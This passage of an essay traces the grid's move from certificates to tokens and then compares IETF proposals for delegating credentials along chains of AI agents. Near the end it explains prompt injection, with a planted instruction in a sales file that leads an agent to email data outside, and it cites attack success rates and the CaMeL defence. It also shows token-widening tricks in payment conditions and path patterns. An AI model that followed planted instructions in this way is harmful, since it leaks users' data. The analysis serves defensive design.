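HTCondor's plan to drop GSI all but forced WLCG to begin with the services that accept jobs at each site. Bockelman dates CMS's conversion of these services to 2021, but the wider campaign continued into 2022. According to the timeline that WLCG (2022) drew up that August, the Open Science Grid ran a campaign to remove the Globus software from the job services that supported ATLAS or CMS by 1 May 2022. EGI started its own campaign a month later, and most of its sites had complied by August.

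Storage took longer to move to tokens because sites first had to replace GridFTP, the grid's old file-transfer method, which could not use them. Bockelman reports that most storage systems added token support in 2023.

The first full-scale test of tokens was WLCG's data challenge of 12 to 24 February 2024, in which the experiments moved many millions of files between storage sites. At the peak, tokens authorized about half of CMS's data movement by volume. WLCG had hoped that enough storage systems would support tokens for the whole exercise to run without certificates. Dack (2024) acknowledges in *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens* that this goal was "not wholly met".

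The challenge also exposed a serious problem with short token lifetimes. An experiment's data management software got a token from the experiment's issuer and passed it to the File Transfer Service (FTS), which copies the files. A transfer could wait in the queue for several days, long after its token had expired. FTS therefore exchanged each token for one it could renew, and kept renewing it. Dack, Agostini and colleagues report in *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens* (2025) that the exchange and renewal requests overloaded both FTS and the issuers of some experiments.

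Token use in normal operations was below the February peak. Tokens covered about 5 percent of CMS's regular FTS traffic in both May and September 2025. ATLAS's share rose from about 25 percent to about 50 percent over the same months, according to WLCG's *Token Transition overview* (2025) and Litmaath's *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens* (2025).

### How many tokens an issuer can supply

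The experiments' tokens come from INDIGO IAM, a program developed in Italy. In WLCG's measurements from May 2025, it could issue roughly 1,000 new access tokens per second, handle about 700 exchanges per second for a refresh token, or handle about 900 renewals per second.

Balci and colleagues estimate that the grid makes about five million file transfers a day, each needing one token to read at one site and another to write at a second site. That is ten million tokens a day, or about 116 a second on average. If each transfer waited a day in the queue and FTS renewed both tokens every 20 minutes, the issuers would together have to handle more than 8,000 renewals a second. Real queues are less uniform, but the calculation shows why renewal caused more trouble than the first request.

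The measurements are also limited because by October 2024 the team could no longer risk high-rate stress tests on the issuers, which the experiments rely on for everything else. The team planned to move the issuers to new servers and then use the old ones for testing.

One cause of the limit was that IAM stored every access token in its database, although sites check tokens with a public key, without contacting the issuer. Dack had expected the developers to stop storing the tokens by the end of 2024, but in September 2025 Litmaath still described the change as part of a coming release.

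In the meantime, ATLAS avoided renewals. From late August 2024 it gave each transfer a token that covered a single file and lasted two weeks, and FTS used that token unchanged. If the token expired, the transfer failed and the data management software had to try again. ATLAS started with 15 sites and did not use tokens at weekends. It requested only one or two tokens a second, with occasional peaks of five, but they accumulated because they lasted so long. The number in the database at one time had peaked at three million by 21 October and 4.3 million by 13 November, still without problems, according to Litmaath (2024) in *Token Transition common aspects*.

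CMS, by contrast, chose tokens that last for hours and cover a whole dataset, so it needs fewer of them. FTS still exchanges and renews the tokens.

A more radical remedy is to let Rucio sign its own tokens. Rucio (2024) listed the advantages as no loss of security, finer control over token lifetimes, no worries about scaling and no extra service whose failure would stop everything. ALICE, another of the collider's experiments, had worked in a similar way for two decades. By February 2025, ATLAS had tested the idea successfully on a small scale, and LHCb planned to try it with its own software.

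This remedy makes more work for sites, which have to configure more than one trusted issuer for each experiment. WLCG also worried that security incidents would become harder to contain and follow up. It considered making tokens broader and longer-lived, which would be easier, but objected that this would work against the aim of improving security.

### Narrow tokens and broad ones

By 2026 the four largest experiments had settled on different limits. Ellis and Elmsheuser (2026) summarized them in *Introduction and News* for a WLCG meeting on 24 June.

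| Experiment | A read token covers | A write token covers |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | one file in one place | one file in one place |
| ATLAS | any file in one place | one file in one place |
| CMS | any file anywhere | one dataset at any site |
| LHCb | one file in one place | one file in one place |

A stolen CMS read token therefore lets a thief read all the experiment's files, much as a stolen proxy would. The token is still safer than a proxy because the thief can't use it to delete anything. All four experiments restrict writing more tightly than CMS restricts reading, which makes sense if they worry more about losing data than leaking it.

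Doidge (2026), in *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment*, recommends considering scope, audience and lifetime together, so that if operations require a looser limit on one, an experiment can tighten the others. ATLAS's two-week tokens are defensible on this view because a thief could use one for a long time, but only to write one file. The original profile did not allow for this because it capped access tokens at six hours. Version 1.1, published on 23 September 2025, set more realistic lifetimes for different uses. WLCG had planned a version 2.0 but chose smaller changes that would not break anything already in use.

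Other research organisations generally want short token lifetimes. Balci and colleagues describe WLCG as a special case because of its size and its long-running jobs, and acknowledge that long lifetimes make its tokens harder to use with other infrastructures. The experiments also used tokens so differently that Kelsey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A workflow based approach to risk assessment and analysis*, had to divide their study of token risks by type of work.

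All of these limits depend on the issuer applying them correctly. According to 2025 notes from a WLCG working group, one participant had found a security problem in how IAM handled paths when renewing tokens, and two teams were investigating. With a chain of proxies, the storage server could, at least in principle, check each restriction itself, but here it sees only the final token and can't tell whether the issuer gave the job more access than Ana requested.

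### Stolen tokens and missing records

A proxy holder had to prove possession of a private key, but the new tokens are bearer tokens, which require no such proof. Bockelman counts this as a disadvantage because every server that receives a token can use it. He notes that some grid services already had the same weakness, since the user automatically delegated a full proxy to them. A more immediate problem was that grid programs wrote tokens into log files, because they had never had to hide the contents of web requests.

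Doidge's working group scored eleven threats in 17 meetings. Members voted without seeing one another's scores, then discussed them. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Leaked or forged tokens scored 8 (impact 4, likelihood 2), and an outage of the issuer scored 6. Three threats scored 12: badly configured access controls, misuse of privileged users' access to data, and misuse of their access to job submission. A server with the wrong permissions will expose its files whichever credential it accepts. The scores are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents, but they suggest that replacing the credential does not remove the largest risks.

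The group recommends that a token for reading files should not also let its holder list directories, so that a thief would have to know a file's name to read it. At a meeting in August 2026, members considered this a huge protection against stolen tokens but noted that they would have to check whether storage software obeyed the rule. For mass deletions, Doidge suggests an extra login check or a second person's approval.

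Tokens also disrupted the grid's records. EGI's accounting software attributed each job to an experiment using the VOMS information in its proxy. Token-only jobs lacked this information, and the different types of token had no common field for the experiment's name. At Fermilab, several experiments also shared the same "pilot" jobs, which fetch work from a queue. A site could tell from the pilot's token that it came from Fermilab, but not which experiment it was working for.

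HTCondor's developers agreed to record the missing information in another way, and a working version had passed its tests by September 2025. Until sites received it, the collider's experiments could keep putting proxies in their jobs. This workaround weakens the case for tokens during the transition, because an intruder who finds both credentials on a cluster will take the proxy, which isn't bound by the token's limits.

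### The deadlines of 2025 and 2026

WLCG described the dates in its 2022 timeline as tentative, and it missed several of them.

| Goal | Target set in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off VOMS administration for some experiments | February 2023 | The four largest experiments switched it off in June 2024 |
| Enough storage for a data challenge with tokens only | March 2024 | Partly met |
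| Jobs read data and store results with tokens | March 2025 | Still in tests at CMS in September 2025 |
| Users no longer need certificates | March 2026 | Not met by August 2026 |

An outside deadline helped with the first of these, because the VOMS administration program ran only on CentOS 7, a version of Linux whose support ended on 30 June 2024. WLCG's *Token Transition update* (2024) records that ATLAS switched the program off on 3 June and CMS, the last of the four, on 27 June. Only minor problems followed. The shutdowns retired the membership database but not the proxies, because IAM can also issue VOMS credentials.

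The March 2025 goal for jobs was harder because each experiment had to change its own software. CMS jobs could use tokens when available, but in September 2025 they did so only in tests. If an upload with a token failed, the job tried again with a proxy. ATLAS had not yet used tokens for its jobs' data but hoped to start before the end of the year. Storage systems still lacked token support for tape.

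Litmaath's revised schedule called for token-only CMS jobs by the third quarter of 2026, a "Token Grand Challenge" in the fourth, and another data challenge in early 2027. Certificates and VOMS would disappear by the first quarter of 2028. Notes of 4 August 2026 by the Token Trust & Traceability WG (2026) record an expectation that user certificates "will be gone in a few years".

WLCG can't keep using certificates for as long as it likes, because other organisations control much of what certificates depend on. The 2025 working group discussed a Google Chrome change that would stop public certificate authorities from issuing one certificate for both servers and clients. Members wanted to end full dependence on certificates within one or two years.

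CILogon, a login service for researchers, stopped issuing user certificates in 2025. By then LIGO and all the experiments hosted at Fermilab had moved to tokens, though some still used server certificates for a few tasks. Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan, had not moved, so its American users had to register for new certificates from other authorities, mainly CERN and the Japanese laboratory KEK.

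## What proposals for AI agents take from these systems

Ana now asks her assistant, an AI agent, to prepare the monthly sales report. The assistant works out the steps itself and hands the data gathering to a research agent at another company, which asks a file agent to fetch one spreadsheet from the storage server. Ana chose the assistant but not the other two agents, and nobody listed in advance which agents or files the job would need.

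Agents act through tools, which are functions such as "read a file" or "send an email". Two common protocols carry the requests. Anthropic's MCP connects agents to tools, and Google's A2A connects agents to one another. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic examined about 2,000 MCP servers and found that none authenticated callers. MCP now has optional OAuth support, but this identifies only the last caller, not the chain of delegation behind it.

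The IETF's OAuth working group added agents that act for users to its charter in June 2026. According to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), several dozen individual drafts already dealt with some part of agent identity or delegation. They propose two main designs. In one, a central server approves and records every hop. In the other, each agent narrows its own token and the relying party checks the chain.

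### A server that approves every hop

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, extends OAuth token exchange. The "act" claim in a token can name the agents in a chain, but it does not record what each one was allowed to do, and the authorization server writes it without proof from the agents. The proposal adds a list of signed records, one for each hop between agents.

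1. Ana approves the assistant through an ordinary OAuth login. Its token has no delegation records yet.
2. The assistant sends this token to the authorization server with the research agent's identifier and the scope it wants to pass on.
3. The server checks that the token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is within the assistant's own, and that the research agent is genuine and active. It may also ask Ana.
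4. The server issues the research agent a token that contains a record of the hop.
5. The research agent repeats the exchange for the file agent, and the server puts a second record in front of the first.

A simplified version of the file agent's token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {"sub": "file-agent"},
  "scope": "read-totals",
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "research-agent",
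      "delegatee_id": "file-agent",
      "scope": "read-totals",
      "delegator_signature": "...",
      "as_signature": "..."
    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "assistant",
      "delegatee_id": "research-agent",
      "scope": "read-totals read-targets",
      "delegator_signature": "...",
      "as_signature": "..."
    }
  ]
}
```

The storage server verifies the authorization server's signature on each record and checks that each hop connects to the next and that none widens the scope. Revoking any agent's identifier invalidates the whole chain. Under ordinary token exchange, by contrast, earlier actors have no effect on the decision. The new rule is closer to Cantor's condition for SAML, which required the relying party to consider every delegate.

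However, the storage server can't always repeat the scope check. The scope field in each record is optional, and without it the server has only the final scope. Some companies may also write their limits in a full policy language, and a program can't always determine whether one policy is narrower than another. Liu and colleagues let the storage server accept the authorization server's signature as evidence in that case, so in practice the narrowing may depend entirely on the authorization server.

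The agents' own signatures are supposed to reduce this dependence, because a compromised authorization server cannot forge the assistant's signature. But these signatures are recommended rather than mandatory, so they protect Ana only if the storage server requires them. Otherwise, the compromised server could leave them out.

Liu and colleagues recommend a default limit of five hops. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five records could take up 5 KB, and many web servers accept only 8 KB of request headers. The token can instead link to the chain, but the storage server then has to make another request to fetch it.

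If Ana cancels the assistant's authority, every token derived from it becomes invalid. Cancelling only the research agent's hop also stops the file agent. The storage server can find out about a cancellation by asking the authorization server or subscribing to notices. It can also rely on short token lifetimes (5 to 15 minutes is recommended), but then a cancelled agent may keep working until its token expires.

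The best argument for this design is that the authorization server has current information. It can refuse a delegate whose authority Ana cancelled a minute ago, and it can log a hop before the new agent does anything. It can also ask her to approve the hop first, which Liu and colleagues recommend when the delegate is new to her, the operation is risky, or the hop leads to another company. Many companies already run OAuth servers, so they could extend a system they know.

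But a request for consent at three in the morning will hold up the report until Ana wakes. She can avoid this with a standing authorization, such as letting the assistant delegate file reading to any agent at the research company, but then she no longer approves each delegate. Every hop also needs a working authorization server, and a hop to another company may need two that trust each other.

### Agents that narrow their own tokens

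IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a problem with using existing bearer tokens for agents that work across companies. The tokens' scopes are typically fixed at issue, and there is no built-in way to narrow them over several hops and let the relying party verify the narrowing. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them. An authorization server signs the first token and binds it to the assistant's key. The assistant can then sign a narrower token for the research agent, which can sign one for the file agent, and neither has to contact the server.

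The file agent's token could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "fingerprint of the research agent's key",
  "cnf": "file agent's public key",
  "exp": "03:10",
  "del_depth": 2,
  "del_max_depth": 3,
  "par_hash": "hash of the research agent's token",
  "tools": {
    "read_file": {"path": {"exact": "/ana/sales/totals.csv"}}
  }
}
```

The storage server needs the whole chain and the public key of the first issuer. It carries out the following checks.

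1. The first token has a valid signature from an issuer that the storage server trusts.
2. The holder of each token signed the next one. Each later token also contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can substitute a broader parent.
3. No token expires later than its parent, raises the depth limit, adds a tool or loosens a limit on an argument.
4. The requested tool and arguments fit the last token.
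5. The file agent has signed this particular request, including the tool, the arguments and the time.

The research agent has to hand over its own token as part of the chain, but the file agent can't use that token without the research agent's private key. A holder who passes on the wider version of a macaroon has no such protection.

Niyikiza writes the main rule as C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C is the set of permitted combinations of tool and arguments. These sets are usually infinite, so the storage server compares the written limits instead. A child's numerical range must lie within its parent's. If the parent uses a regular expression (a text pattern), the child must use the same expression or one exact value that matches it.

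An attacker can exploit a careless comparison. Suppose that a parent token allows payments with `amount < 10000`, and a child token has this condition:

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

The child's condition starts with the parent's limit, but it allows payments of up to a million because "and" takes precedence over "or". A program that checked only the start would wrongly accept the condition as keeping the parent's limit. Niyikiza solves this by requiring brackets around each added clause.

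The March version of the draft has its own error in how it compares file patterns. An asterisk stands for any characters except a path separator, so `/ana/*` covers `/ana/notes.txt` but not `/ana/private/diary.txt`. Yet the comparison rule accepts `/ana/private/*` as a narrower version of `/ana/*`, because it begins with the same text and is longer. An agent could therefore give another agent access to a folder that the first agent can't open.

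Macaroons and Biscuit avoid this problem by testing the request against every restriction in the chain, and SPKI computes the intersection of the grants. Niyikiza's storage server tests the request against only the last token, so enforcing the earlier limits depends on comparing the tokens correctly. Comparing tokens has the advantage that anyone with the chain can check the narrowing before an agent makes a request. Testing the request against the earlier tokens as well would catch the file-pattern error.

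Niyikiza describes the comparison rules as new and advises caution with some of them. An automated search of cases with up to eight constraints and eight values found no counterexamples to the rules about sets, but the rules for patterns and similar constraints were still being verified in March.

The depth limit works much like the one in grid proxy certificates, a kind of limit that SPKI's designers had rejected. One of Niyikiza's reasons for the limit is that every hop adds another agent whose judgement the storage server has to trust.

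Niyikiza also brings back permission to delegate without permission to act, which SPKI's designers dropped. A planning agent may hold a token that lets it delegate tool calls but not make them. If it creates a token for calling tools, that token must be bound to a different key. The old objection still applies, because a hijacked planning agent can create a second key and grant itself the permission. The storage server can check that the keys differ, but not whether the same agent holds both.

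Niyikiza's design doesn't provide for cancelling individual tokens and relies on expiry instead. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 90 days but strongly encourages much shorter ones, and its example starts with a one-hour token. A child token can't expire later than its parent, so Ana's first token must be valid until the overnight job ends.

### A second offline design

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes a closely related format with simpler permissions, such as `files.read` or `files.*`, and limits such as a maximum number of rows. The child gets only the authority that the parent both has and asks to pass on. If the research agent may read 5,000 rows and tries to grant 10,000, the file agent gets 5,000. The child's token must repeat every limit in the parent's token, because a missing limit would mean unlimited access.

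Asor also allows tokens to be cancelled before they expire. Each token can refer to a status list, which the storage server downloads and keeps. Cancelling a token can also stop those derived from it, if the storage server's policy allows for this. The server may accept a cancelled token until it downloads a new list. SPKI's dated revocation lists had a similar delay.

Asor's draft requires a valid signature on every token but specifies whose key to trust only for the first, leaving the rest to implementers. Niyikiza's draft fills this gap by requiring the parent token's holder to sign the child. Without such a rule, someone who copied the research agent's token might be able to create a child token for their own key. Both drafts call the depth limit `del_max_depth`, but they count depth differently. A limit of three allows three tokens after the first in Niyikiza's draft but only two in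 Asor's.

The case for both designs is strongest when agents make many quick calls across company boundaries. Contacting an authorization server for every hop would slow the agents down and could overload the server, as token renewals did on the scientific grids. With an offline chain, the storage company can also enforce the limits itself instead of trusting another company's server to have done so.

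Some checks still need shared records. An attacker who captures one of the file agent's signed requests could replay it for about a minute. Niyikiza therefore requires servers to record the requests they have accepted for payments, deletions and other actions with lasting effects. Chains can also be too long for web headers, since one token is typically 1 to 4 KB.

Asor treats the online and offline approaches as parts of one design. A server that handles every hop already has the information that an offline chain has to prove, so a company could use such a server to issue and cancel tokens while other companies check the chains offline.

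### Ancestors and current status

Liu and colleagues build mainly on token exchange and cite neither SPKI nor macaroons. Niyikiza credits the capability systems of the 1960s, along with macaroons and Biscuit, and uses Hardy's confused deputy to describe the problem. Niyikiza's design adds proof of possession to the macaroon idea and replaces Biscuit's logic language with fixed types of limit. Asor calls SDSI/SPKI the "historical standards-track ancestor", although the SPKI specification was experimental. The two offline designs are much closer to SPKI than the third is, because they give permissions to keys and let keyholders sign narrower grants.

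All three remain individual proposals. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless somebody replaces or adopts it. Liu and colleagues' first version, from 7 June 2026, expires on 8 December. Niyikiza published a revision on 15 June that expires on 17 December, and Asor's second version expires on 7 March 2027. Niyikiza reports a working reference implementation, whereas Liu and colleagues describe none. In a message to the OAuth group, Niyikiza asked members to review the comparison rules and to say whether they thought the problem was within the group's scope.

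Other engineers are working on similar formats. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, propose that an application sign further tokens with the key bound to its own token. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, puts the delegation chain in a web header and requires a check of every link. These proposals share the main idea but use different formats, so companies that adopted different ones could have the same problem as the SPKI vendors whose products could not read one another's certificates.

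### AIP and its tests

Prakash published working code in Python and Rust, not just a draft. AIP uses a signed JWT for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The Biscuit's first block sets the tools, budget, depth and expiry. Each agent that delegates adds a block with narrower limits and a written reason. The last agent can add a block that reports its result and cost, but by default nobody else verifies that report.

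Verifying tokens takes little time. On one Apple computer, verifying a single-hop token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Verifying a chain of five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds in either language, and the chain was about 2.2 to 2.4 KB. Prakash also ran ten tests in which one agent delegated to another, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or 0.086 percent.

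These figures make it unlikely that cryptography will be a bottleneck, but all the programs in the tool-call test ran on one machine. Prakash did not compare AIP with a real OAuth server, so the tests don't show how much time an offline chain saves.

Prakash tested AIP and plain signed JWTs against six kinds of attack, including expired tokens, altered tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the grant, and ran each one 100 times. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while plain signed JWTs stopped 67 percent. Repeating such attacks adds little evidence, because the software should produce the same result every time.

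Plain JWTs failed the two kinds of test that depended on AIP's own rules, a delegation beyond the depth limit and one with no written reason. An attacker could satisfy the rule requiring a reason by writing any reason. None of the six kinds of test checked whether somebody could mislead an agent that held a valid token. No independent evaluation of AIP seems to have appeared yet.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

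The best-known recent theft of an AI product's credentials required no delegation chain. Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites and can connect to the companies' customer records at Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that an attacker had stolen Drift's OAuth tokens and used them to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google's researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

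These were bearer tokens, so the attacker could use them without deceiving the chat agent. Proof of possession would have made the tokens useless unless the attacker had also taken the matching private keys. Niyikiza and Asor require this protection, while Liu and colleagues only recommend it. Narrower tokens could have reduced the data exposed. Central control eventually helped, because it let Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

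### How agents differ from earlier delegates

An agent can misuse its authority even if nobody has stolen its credentials. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. Suppose a document in Ana's sales folder contains an instruction to email the totals to an outside address. If the assistant is allowed to read the folder and send email, it can follow the instruction without exceeding its authority, and every signature will be correct.

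Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy does not fully solve this problem. Unlike his compiler, Ana's assistant uses the right person's authority, on a task she gave it, but the reason for sending the email comes from a stranger. Asor correctly points out that prompt injection can't give a child token authority its parent lacked, but Ana's assistant doesn't need any more authority. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens do not control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often.

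*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how often such attacks succeed. In a public competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about 3 percent, but an attacker can keep trying. The agents used models from early 2025, so the rate may not apply to newer models.

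*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of capabilities to data. Its system, CaMeL, plans the task from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. It then labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may receive it. Before calling a tool, it checks the labels against rules about who may receive what, which someone still has to write. In a standard set of tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with these protections, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. Niyikiza cites this work to support enforcing limits outside the model.

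Those rules are difficult to write because people give agents goals, not lists of permissions. The physicist on the computing grid could list her data before submitting a job, but an agent often discovers what it needs while working. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user approves the statement "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and the assistant then delegates inventory operations. The token records this as a medium "semantic expansion" of what the user said.

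In a shorter example from the same draft, an agent whose policy allows only `cart_op` delegates `inventory_check`. A shop might consider checking stock part of managing a cart, but a program comparing the two policies would find that the second allows something the first does not. Read literally, the example breaks the draft's own rule against expanding authority. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires an attorney to do what the principal would reasonably expect, which covers many cases that nobody wrote down, but a storage server can't apply that test to a token.

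Agents can also create other agents much faster than a person can appoint an attorney, and a limit on chain depth does little to control their number. If every agent delegates to ten others, a five-hop limit still allows 100,000 agents at the fifth hop alone. Asor notes that the token format does not limit how many children a parent can have, so the system that issues the tokens has to set any such limit.

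Spending limits have the same weakness. In AIP, a budget is a limit on each token, not a running balance. An agent with a 50-cent budget can give ten sub-agents 50 cents each, and every token will pass the check even if the sub-agents spend five dollars in total. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. A shared budget would need a server to keep the account, as with Neuman's electronic cheques.
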